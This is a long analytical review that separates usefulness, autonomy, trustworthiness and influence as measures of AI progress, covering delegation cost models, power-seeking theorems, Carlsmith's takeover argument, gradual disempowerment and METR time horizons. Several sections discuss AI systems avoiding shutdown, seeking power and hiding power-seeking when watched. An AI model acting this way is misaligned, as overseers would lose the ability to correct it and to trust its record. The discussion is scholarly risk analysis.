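# Usefulness, Autonomy, Trustworthiness and Influence as Separate Measures of AI Progress

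## Four properties of an AI system and how they differ

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can mean a gain in usefulness, autonomy, trustworthiness or influence. A more useful system saves its users more work, a more autonomous one finishes longer jobs without help, a more trustworthy one gives people better grounds for relying on it, and a more influential one has more effect on what people believe, own and decide. Writers often treat these as the same thing. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to August 2026, observe that people tend to describe the recent history of AI as a single progression toward autonomy. They note that "more agentic" may refer to a stronger model, richer software around the same model, longer tasks, or a setting where actions have heavier consequences. Any of these can change while the others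 stay the same. For example, a strong model may have no means of acting at all, and giving a weak model the password to a bank account makes its actions more consequential without making the model stronger.

### Models, agents and tests

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a harness, that carries out some of its output as actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness also supplies the model's tools and memory, sets its permissions, and runs any checks its builders included.

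Beyond this core, there is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes doing tasks independently on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes the model directing its own process and tool use. A system can meet only one of these definitions. For example, a fixed script that calls a model at each step and delivers a finished report does the task independently, but the model doesn't direct the process or the use of tools.

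A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its construct validity is how well it measures the property people use it to measure. A benchmark on which agents work alone may have good construct validity for what agents can finish alone but poor validity for usefulness, because the score omits the time someone would spend checking the results. Capability benchmarks also don't measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. An agent that can delete a database may never do so, or may do so once in a thousand runs, and a capability score does not distinguish between these cases.

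Any test of an AI system measures more than the model. Zhu and Cai write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. They base their case partly on SWE-agent, a coding harness that gave the model special commands for moving around a code repository, editing files and running tests. Its designers argued that the choice of commands materially affected the results. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories, on its first attempt. That number is long out of date, but as Zhu and Cai say, it still follows that nobody can credit a score to the model alone if a redesigned interface would have changed it.

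Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) reach the same view from a regulatory perspective in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, arguing that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. Developers also retrain models and adjust thresholds over time, while users keep the habits they formed on the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that an update can remove the grounds for relying on a system without the user noticing.

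### What would count as more of each

**Usefulness** is the value a system adds for a user or organization over the best alternative, after the costs of checking and correcting it:

usefulness = value with the system − value with the best alternative − cost of checking and correcting

The unit can be hours, money or errors avoided, per task or per month. The second term is easy to get wrong. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on levels of artificial general intelligence, says the informative comparison for a self-driving car is with a person driving a modern car with safety aids, because that is what people would otherwise use. Some of a system's ability can also go unused. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults, but suggests that in practice it might perform one level lower, because most people found it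 hard to write the prompts that brought out its best work. A better interface would have made it more useful with no change to the model.

**Autonomy** covers three things, and using one word for them causes a lot of confusion. Autonomous capability is what a system can complete without human help when allowed to try. Testers can measure it as the share of tasks the system finishes unaided, or as a time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the system completes at a stated success rate. Granted autonomy is what the system may do without human approval, which can be recorded as a list of permitted actions or a level on an agreed scale. Exercised autonomy is what the system does without human involvement when in use, which can be measured from logs as the number of actions or minutes between human interventions.

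*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, distinguishes the first two properties by treating capability as belonging to the system and permission as a relation between the system and the place where it works. Being able to give patients their medicine does not authorize a machine to do so in a clinic.

**Trustworthiness** consists of the properties of a system that justify relying on it for a stated purpose. Trust is the willingness of a person or institution to rely on the system. People can easily trust a system more or less than its properties justify, because trust also depends on who is using it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the user's expertise and personality predicted trust.

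The words "for a stated purpose" matter because trustworthiness depends on what a system is trusted to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) hold that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep to some contract, and that any discussion of trust should specify the contract. They describe a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin. It seems clear that nobody should trust it to be correct. But suppose it judges one group of loan applicants well and another badly, and the loan officer knows this. She can rely on it for the first group, although its overall accuracy is unchanged. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of trustworthiness. A better measure would be closer to a profile of how often the system fails at a task, on which cases, how badly, and whether anyone can tell in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley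 model trustworthiness as a profile for a system in a context of use, with levels that separate tolerable change from change that somebody must act on.

Warranted trust rests on evidence that a system is trustworthy for the purpose and goes no further than that evidence. The literature has two versions of this idea. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines appropriate trust as a match between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is. Over-trust is believing the system more trustworthy than it is, and under-trust is the reverse. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) connects over-trust with misuse of a system and under-trust with disuse. In the other version, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness produced it. Someone who relies on a sound system because she likes its name meets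 the first definition by luck but doesn't meet the second, and she could come to rely on an unsound system for the same reason. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), laboratory researchers typically vary how trustworthy a tool is and record how far people rely on it. This measures reliance rather than trust, since a person may rely on a tool she distrusts when she is short of time.

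**Influence** also has two parts. Influence held is the effect a system already has on beliefs, resources or decisions, whether or not it sought any. Depending on what is affected, it can be measured in percentage points of changed opinion, money moved, or the share of decisions that follow the system's output. A recommendation program with a hundred million users may hold a great deal of influence but be unable to plan. Influence-acquiring capacity is the ability to gain lasting effect beyond what the system was given. A test of it would record how often a system gains access, money or followers it was not given, and how long it keeps them.

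The closest thing to a published scale for influence is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 0-to-5 rating of what they call efficacy. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters (a simulation, a setting where people carry out the effects, or the physical world). For the first part, they suggest a number between 0 and 1 called empowerment, which captures how far an agent's actions can alter what it will later sense. They class an agent below 0.33 as constrained and one at 0.67 or above as comprehensive. An agent that could change its own screen in many ways would score well on empowerment while affecting nobody, which is presumably why the scale needs its second part. In their own examples, which they rate by judgment, AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 out of 5 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets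 1 for efficacy and Claude gets 3. The scale doesn't account for how an agent got its powers, so an agent whose owner gave it broad powers scores the same as one that acquired them itself.

### Whether autonomy rises with capability

Morris and colleagues rate performance by percentile against skilled adults (the 50th for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Exceptional") and rate generality as narrow or general. They rate autonomy separately, from level 0, where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to level 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. They list the performance levels that "unlock" each level of autonomy, and they expected level 5 to need a general system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults. Higher performance makes more autonomy possible, but it doesn't determine how much autonomy a system has in use. For example,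 a learner driver still needs a car that she has to steer, however good self-driving cars become.

The top level of that scale builds trustworthiness into the definition of autonomy. Morris and colleagues say that level 5 implies an agent that acts in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and consults somebody when it should. An agent that lacks those qualities but is allowed to run without oversight anyway has no obvious place on the scale, and it is the case people worry about most.

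Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, turn the same intuition into an office procedure. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 (it gives a result when called) to C5 (it runs an entire operation). The rating sets a ceiling on allowed autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5, and below the ceiling the reviewers choose according to risk, reversibility and who would answer for a failure. Two of the company's systems run one level under their ceilings:

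- A system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data can plan and finish that work from a goal (C4), but a person approves the consequential repairs (A3), since a bad repair job can corrupt other data downstream.
- A system that answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations could carry out tasks (C3) and only gives advice (A2), since nobody can undo a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down the well.

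This is decent evidence that a large firm can keep the two ratings separate in practice. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate whether doing so prevented any accidents.

A third position treats autonomy as separate from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes autonomy as a decision that the developer makes. It compares five versions of one research assistant, with the same model, tools, environment and user request, in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the first level, the user plans and the agent helps on demand. At the fifth, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. A strong agent can therefore be at the lowest level, and a weak one can be at the highest if its job is simple and well-bounded.

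Their proposed measurement does not quite fit their definition. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the tasks without a user, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it fails, a user steps in, at first only to approve or reject and then with more and more help, until the agent succeeds. The score is the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed. If the agent is free to continue without a user, this measures autonomous capability, and the agent's level will rise as models improve, whatever the developer has decided. An agent that must stop and ask will fail the first round however competent the model is. The score therefore reflects either the agent's capability or the requirement to ask, whichever limits it more, and a reader would not know which.

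Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction. This makes autonomy itself a capability, so there is little need to ask whether it rises with capability. But their individual levels also include rules of use. "Partial autonomy", for example, combines the ability to do a range of tasks with a requirement that the person in charge stay ready to take over. Lassiter and Bent explain some of the disagreement by noting that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues rate the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues rate the user's role.

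Distinguishing autonomous capability, granted autonomy and exercised autonomy resolves most of the dispute. Autonomous capability is itself a capability, so it rises as systems become more capable. Granted autonomy is somebody's decision. Zheng and colleagues' ceiling is good advice about that decision, but people can ignore it, and Zhu and Cai's weak model with broad credentials is a case where someone has. These definitions cannot settle the one real question that remains, which is whether people in fact grant systems more autonomy, and let more of what they do go unchecked, as the systems get better.

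Zhu and Cai would replace the single ladder with a distinction between policy competence (the model chooses better actions through the same interface), action coverage (the harness gives it access to more tools and devices) and assurance (authorization, verification, containment and recovery become more reliable). A narrow coding agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates someone's account by clicking through the interface. Assurance is the closest of the three to trustworthiness, and in the systems they examined it was often less well documented than competence and coverage. None of these frameworks has a scale for usefulness after accounting for the work of checking.

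### One coding agent, with approval and without

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in two separate runs, with the same model, tools and task. In the first run, the harness waits for her approval before every action, and in the second it never waits. In this invented example, the fix would take her 60 minutes by hand with her usual tools. The agent needs 40 actions, each approval takes her one minute, and reading the finished change takes her ten.

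With approvals, the run takes 50 minutes of her time and saves 10. Without them, it takes 10 minutes and saves 50, minus the expected time spent repairing damage. Let q be the chance that the agent does something harmful that she would have stopped, and R the minutes needed to repair it. Approvals save time overall when qR is greater than 40. If a typical accident takes eight hours to repair (R = 480), the break-even point is q = 1/12. If such accidents happen in fewer than one in twelve runs, the approvals take more time than they save. Removing them can therefore raise or lower usefulness. Zhu and Cai point out more generally that having to confirm every action can eliminate the value of delegating.

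The agent's autonomous capability does not change, but the approved run is a poor test of it because her refusals may have steered the agent toward the answer.

The autonomy granted to the agent jumps between the approved run and the unapproved run, but the size of the jump depends on the scale. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, it is one step, from A3, where people approve or supervise actions, to A4, where they set goals and limits in advance. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the approved run doesn't fit any level well, because the agent makes the plan, as at the upper levels, but waits for permission before each action, as at the lowest. The unapproved run is level 5 if all she can do is switch the agent off.

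On paper, exercised autonomy rises from none of the 40 actions to all of them. The actual change depends on whether the programmer was reading the approval prompts. Zhu and Cai warn that people get used to such prompts, and a programmer who clicks "yes" forty times without looking changes little by removing them. Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about safety rules. They say that an agent that can earn money only after a simple click of approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no click.

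The model's propensities are the same in both runs, provided that it does not behave differently when nobody reviews its actions. The trustworthiness of the whole system can differ, because the programmer was one of its safeguards. Without her, the system is as trustworthy as before for proposing a fix, but less trustworthy for changing live code without breaking it, unless tests or some other check take her place. If her team has seen a hundred good approved runs, it has evidence about the agent and the programmer together. The evidence about the agent alone comes from how many actions she refused and what they were.

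Influence held grows in the sense that forty decisions have passed from her to the agent. What those decisions can affect depends on the environment. If the agent works on an isolated copy of the code and she reads the result before it goes live, they affect almost nothing else. If it has credentials for the running service, any of the forty could affect customers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three kinds of environment don't clearly cover direct action on live software. Zhu and Cai's account handles it better because it lists live digital services separately. The model's skill at gaining further access is the same in both runs, but the system's influence-acquiring capacity still goes up because the agent no longer needs her approval when it requests a second set of credentials.

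## Arguments that link the properties

The programmer in the last example should drop her approvals once they take more time than they save. Firms face the same choice about many kinds of work. The simplest reason to expect useful systems to gain autonomy is that checking costs money and finds fewer errors as systems become more reliable.

### From usefulness to granted autonomy

Suppose a firm gives a system a long run of similar jobs. The system does each job correctly with probability p. A correct job is worth V, and a failure that nobody catches costs L. For c per job, the firm can pay a reviewer, who catches a share d of the failures. If a caught failure simply leaves the firm with nothing, the average job is worth:

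- without review: pV − (1 − p)L
- with review: pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

With V = 100, L = 1,000, c = 20 and d = 0.9, the results are:

| Success rate p | Worth without review | Worth with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −10 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 70 |
| 0.978 | about 76 | about 76 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 78 |

Review prevents losses of (1 − p)dL per job and costs c, so it pays when the failure rate, 1 − p, is above c/(dL). Here that threshold is 20/900, or about 2.2%, so review stops paying once the success rate reaches about 0.978. The threshold doesn't depend on V, the value of a correct job.

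The success rate at which a firm should stop reviewing a system's work depends heavily on L, the cost of an uncaught failure. If L is 100, the firm should stop at a success rate of 0.778. If L is 10,000, it should keep reviewing until the success rate reaches 0.9978. A firm could therefore be right to let a system write internal notes unsupervised while checking every payment it makes, even if the system is equally reliable at both.

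The success rate also determines whether to use the system at all. Suppose an employee working by hand is worth 60 per job. The firm should leave the work to the employee if the success rate is below 0.9, use the system with review if it is between 0.9 and 0.978, and use the system without review if it is above 0.978. Usefulness and granted autonomy rise together here because both depend on reliability.

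Granted autonomy can also rise because reviewers catch fewer failures. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents produce too much for developers to inspect all of it, and that requiring them to try leads to overload and fatigue. In the model, fatigue lowers d, the share of failures a reviewer catches. If d falls from nine in ten to half, the switching point falls from 0.978 to 0.96, and the firm has a reason to stop reviewing a system that has not improved. Aleti and colleagues propose that developers instead inspect selected evidence, such as whether the work meets its requirements and where the agent was uncertain. If that cut the cost of review to 5 and still caught nine failures in ten, review would be worthwhile up to a success rate of about 0.994. They present this as a vision for the field, without data on how many failures it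 would catch.

The loss may also fall on somebody else. Suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the 1,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. At a success rate of 0.95, the firm gets 90 per job without review and 74.5 with it, so it stops reviewing. If we count everybody's losses, each job is worth 45 without review and 70 with it.

Finally, the firm has to know the failure rate, p. To be 95% confident that p is below 2.2%, the firm needs about 135 jobs in a row without a failure. If an uncaught failure costs 10,000, the firm needs about 1,350. Even then, the record only helps if future jobs resemble the past ones.

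### From past success to warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways for a system to earn warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system reaches its answers and finding that it reasons as it should. Extrinsic trust comes from how the system has behaved. They compare the two to trusting a doctor because she cites respected studies or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust is hard to establish for expert work, because a layperson doesn't know what good reasoning would look like, even if the system is simple enough to follow. A firm deciding whether to delegate such work will therefore often have to rely on the system's record.

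A record justifies trust only if the test behind it was sound. Jacovi and colleagues give three conditions for this:

- The test cases must represent the cases that the system will face.
- Those cases must not change much over time.
- The score must measure what the user is relying on the system to do.

A firm can easily break the first two conditions without noticing. Suppose a system succeeds on 99.8% of routine jobs and 91.8% of unusual ones. If nine in ten jobs are routine, its overall success rate is 99%, and the firm in the delegation model is right to stop reviewing. If the firm then takes on new clients and half of its jobs become unusual, the success rate falls to 95.8%, and an unreviewed job is worth about 54, compared with 72 for a reviewed one. The system hasn't changed, but its record no longer justifies using it without review.

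Records from real use are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which cases turn up, so they may miss a rare but serious failure. Designers can build test sets to check a particular promise, such as equal performance for people of different races, but the cases may not resemble real use. A user can also rely on an expert's judgment, but then she has to trust the expert as well.

Jacovi and colleagues also suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, the system's quality did not cause it. They give the example of a polished interface, which could keep a user's trust even after the model behind it got worse.

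A firm that has stopped reviewing an AI system's work has no reviewer to notice when the failure rate rises, so it learns of failures only through the losses they cause. Past success is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness when the system can tell that people are watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that punishing a system whenever people see it seeking power could reward it for seeking power discreetly, in which case a clean record would show only that nobody had caught it.

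### From capability to seeking power

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. If the idea is right, systems with very different goals would share a reason to seek power, and more capable systems would be better at acting on it.

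Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

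The best-known mathematical result on the subject comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states, actions that move an agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state s as

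POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent could do well from there whichever of these reward functions it had.

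For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent stays in that state forever and the average reward is 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favor keeping options open. To define "most," they take any reward function, consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms, and the right-hand room offers every option that the left-hand room does, and more. For any reward function that favors going left, swapping the rewards between matching states gives one that favors going right. So at least as many of the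 shuffled versions favor going right as favor going left.

Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and the best policy avoids it in the other 18. With a thousand such states, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one assignment in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands available, so most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

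The theorem is about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Seeking power also isn't always the best way to get reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a few that offer a lot of reward can raise it.

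In the most interesting objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If real agents would go there too, designers could easily keep them harmless by adding a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. The objection seems correct about the counting argument, since whoever builds the model decides whether shutdown is one state or a thousand.

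Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards have little to do with how an agent came to have its values. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favor one of the many other terrible things he could do to her, but this doesn't make him lucky to be decent, because he got his values through his upbringing and not by shuffling. AI systems don't get their values by shuffling in training either.

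Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns one of the set of goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This setup is closer to how people make AI systems, but training might still favor the harmless goals in that set. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason to worry that training might instead favor power-seeking, because seeking power often leads to useful outcomes, which training rewards.

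In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker version of the claim. He defines power as the ability to bring about a larger set of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that more power is, in several senses, a convergent goal for agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals are unknown. He also proves that nobody can rank all situations by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

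In his proof, there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and get one of the other nine at random, or raise the chance of one to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers to rule it out (an expected utility of 1, against 0.92). An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its chance (0.25, against 0.11). Ranking the two options by how much power they give therefore can't predict both choices.

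The exception is near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can get what it wants, whatever that is. Suppose an agent expects utility u, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it doesn't try to gain such power. If it tries, it succeeds with probability q and gets nearly 1, or fails and gets 0. Trying is the better choice when q is greater than u. An agent that expects 0.9 needs about a 90% chance of success, but one that expects 0.1 needs only about 10%.

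This is probably the best way to state the link between capability and seeking power. Greater capability can raise q, but what the agent does also depends on its goals, how well it is already doing and how bad failure would be. Tarsney adds that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and that power in his sense does not have to come at anyone's expense. For example, if a group of friends will happily accept whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each of them has absolute power over the choice of pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

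### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses instrumental convergence in a longer argument that does not require agents to be optimal or to maximize utility. The argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith gives this a probability of about 65%.
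2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Planning and awareness of the wider world are useful for many tasks, and developing systems that have them may be the most efficient way to automate those tasks. On the other side, Carlsmith notes that translating text or classifying proteins seems to need neither, and that specialized systems may be enough for much of the economy.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. This is a claim about trustworthiness, and it sets a high standard, because a safe system must not seek power on any input that it would meet in use.
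4. Some deployed systems do seek power in ways that have a large impact. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage as a yardstick. A system that could seek power but has no tendency to do so would not count.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The systems would have to gain influence and keep it while people tried to stop them.
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

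Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Dividing the original 5% by the 65% for premise 1 leaves about 8% for the other five premises together, or roughly 60% each if they were equal. Someone can therefore consider each premise more likely than not and still think the conclusion unlikely. Better evidence of capability mostly affects premise 1. Even certainty about that premise would have raised the original estimate only to about 8%, unless the evidence also changed the probabilities of the later premises.

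Thorstad mainly attacks premises 3 and 4. He accepts that training can go wrong in small ways. For example, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to collect keys, and when keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. But he doubts that systems with a broad understanding of human values would go wrong on the scale the argument needs. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused to give people tumors and gave sensible moral reasons.

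This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction as a person would mean it, but weak evidence about propensity, since a model that describes the right action in a conversation may not take it in a long task with real tools. It also covers only one input, while premise 3 concerns every input a system would meet. Still, Thorstad is right that Carlsmith's argument needs a particular and severe kind of misalignment, and small mistakes in simple systems don't show that this kind is likely.

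### Influence that no system seeks

Premises 3 to 5 all concern systems that seek power, but a system can also gain influence because people keep handing it decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this could end in permanent disempowerment. People transfer important authority to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to make meaningful decisions themselves, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. They could remain alive and prosperous throughout this process, which is called gradual disempowerment.

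The delegation model shows how AI systems could begin to gain influence. Suppose a thousand firms each use a system with a success rate of 0.99 and stop reviewing its work. Each firm benefits, but together they have handed a whole category of decisions to AI systems, even though no firm chose the overall result and none of the systems sought anything.

The effect can build on itself. At a success rate of 0.95, the system with review is worth 70 per job and an employee is worth 60, so the system's usefulness is 10. Suppose that after some years employees are out of practice, and doing the job by hand is worth only 20. The system's usefulness is then 50, although the system hasn't changed. The firm would also accept a much worse system, because a reviewed system now needs a success rate of only 0.7, rather than 0.9, to match the employee. If the reviewers are out of practice too, they catch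 fewer failures and the firm has less reason to pay them. A rise in measured usefulness can therefore be a sign of dependence. Whether skills decline like this in practice is an empirical question.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, and that each step needs its own evidence. People who delegate decisions may keep the right to make the final decision, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A firm that hands its invoicing to an AI system but could take it back next month has lost very little control. It has lost much more if nobody on the staff knows how to do the work, every supplier sells the same model, and a competitor would take its customers during the changeover. People can stay in charge even as they delegate more decisions, so evidence for gradual disempowerment would have to show that taking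 decisions back is getting harder.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that the link between intelligence and power is much weaker than people in AI assume. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and intelligence brings power by definition. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, then physicists would run the world if intelligence brought power, and they don't, so the most powerful people are clearly not the best at it.

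Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel accepts that AI systems could seek power and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But he claims that current training, which makes systems better at specific valuable tasks such as coding, is not strongly correlated with power.

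Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete other firms in the ordinary way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This is a reason to doubt that one brilliant system will seize control, but it makes it more plausible that AI will gain influence by being useful.

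*Three Notions of "Power"*, a forum essay, separates three kinds of power that this debate often mixes up. Dominance is the power to make others obey, as a Chinese emperor could. Bargaining power is the ability to get things in trade, which mostly means money. One of Instagram's founders presumably gained a lot of it when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, although he had at most 13 employees to command. The third kind is the ability to get a specific thing you want. In 1774 an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. The king of France, who had authority and wealth but didn't know this method, died of smallpox the same year.

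Intelligence helps most directly with power that comes from insight, like Jesty's. The essay's guess is that capable AI systems would rely less on dominance than people do. One reader replies that dominance will stay important because defense, law and taxes rest on it, while insight will matter less as intelligence becomes cheap. If the reader is right, a system could be far better than people at science and still depend on whoever controls the police.

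The main reply to Patel is that enough capability can win access. One reader of Patel's essay points out that human groups need leaders because people have different abilities and someone has to coordinate them. An AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and run thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate without anyone needing to earn their loyalty. It could also earn money, persuade people or break into computers, and Carlsmith's first premise covers such skills. Patel's evidence comes from comparing humans with each other, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a much larger gap in ability.

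Comparisons between species don't settle whether greater intelligence brings control either. Carlsmith discusses the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, but points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. People can also control much of how they build AI systems and what they connect them to, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans came about.

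The reply works best for a system whose copies share a goal and can persuade or hack as well as do science. Even then, the copies would start out on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat access, persistence and weak safeguards, along with capability, as conditions for danger from autonomous systems. But a useful system may not need to gain access, because the firm in the delegation model would already have given it the passwords.

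## Tests of systems working alone

The firm in the delegation model needed to know how often a system does a job correctly. Testers usually estimate this by giving an agent a set of tasks, leaving it alone until it finishes or runs out of budget, and scoring the results. Because nobody helps the agent, the score measures autonomous capability. The best-known tests come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which reports its results as time horizons.

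### How METR computes a time horizon

METR needs tasks whose difficulty it can measure by how long they take a person. The suite it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. They take a person from one second to more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and an automated test of success.

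METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), although the ordinary average is five. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly relies on expert estimates.

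The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and METR marks each run as a pass or a fail. Next, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task. METR fits h and b separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

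To get the horizon at any other success rate p, we set the curve equal to p and solve for t:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

A five-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, although people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for five hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure how long people let an agent run in practice, which is a matter of granted and exercised autonomy.

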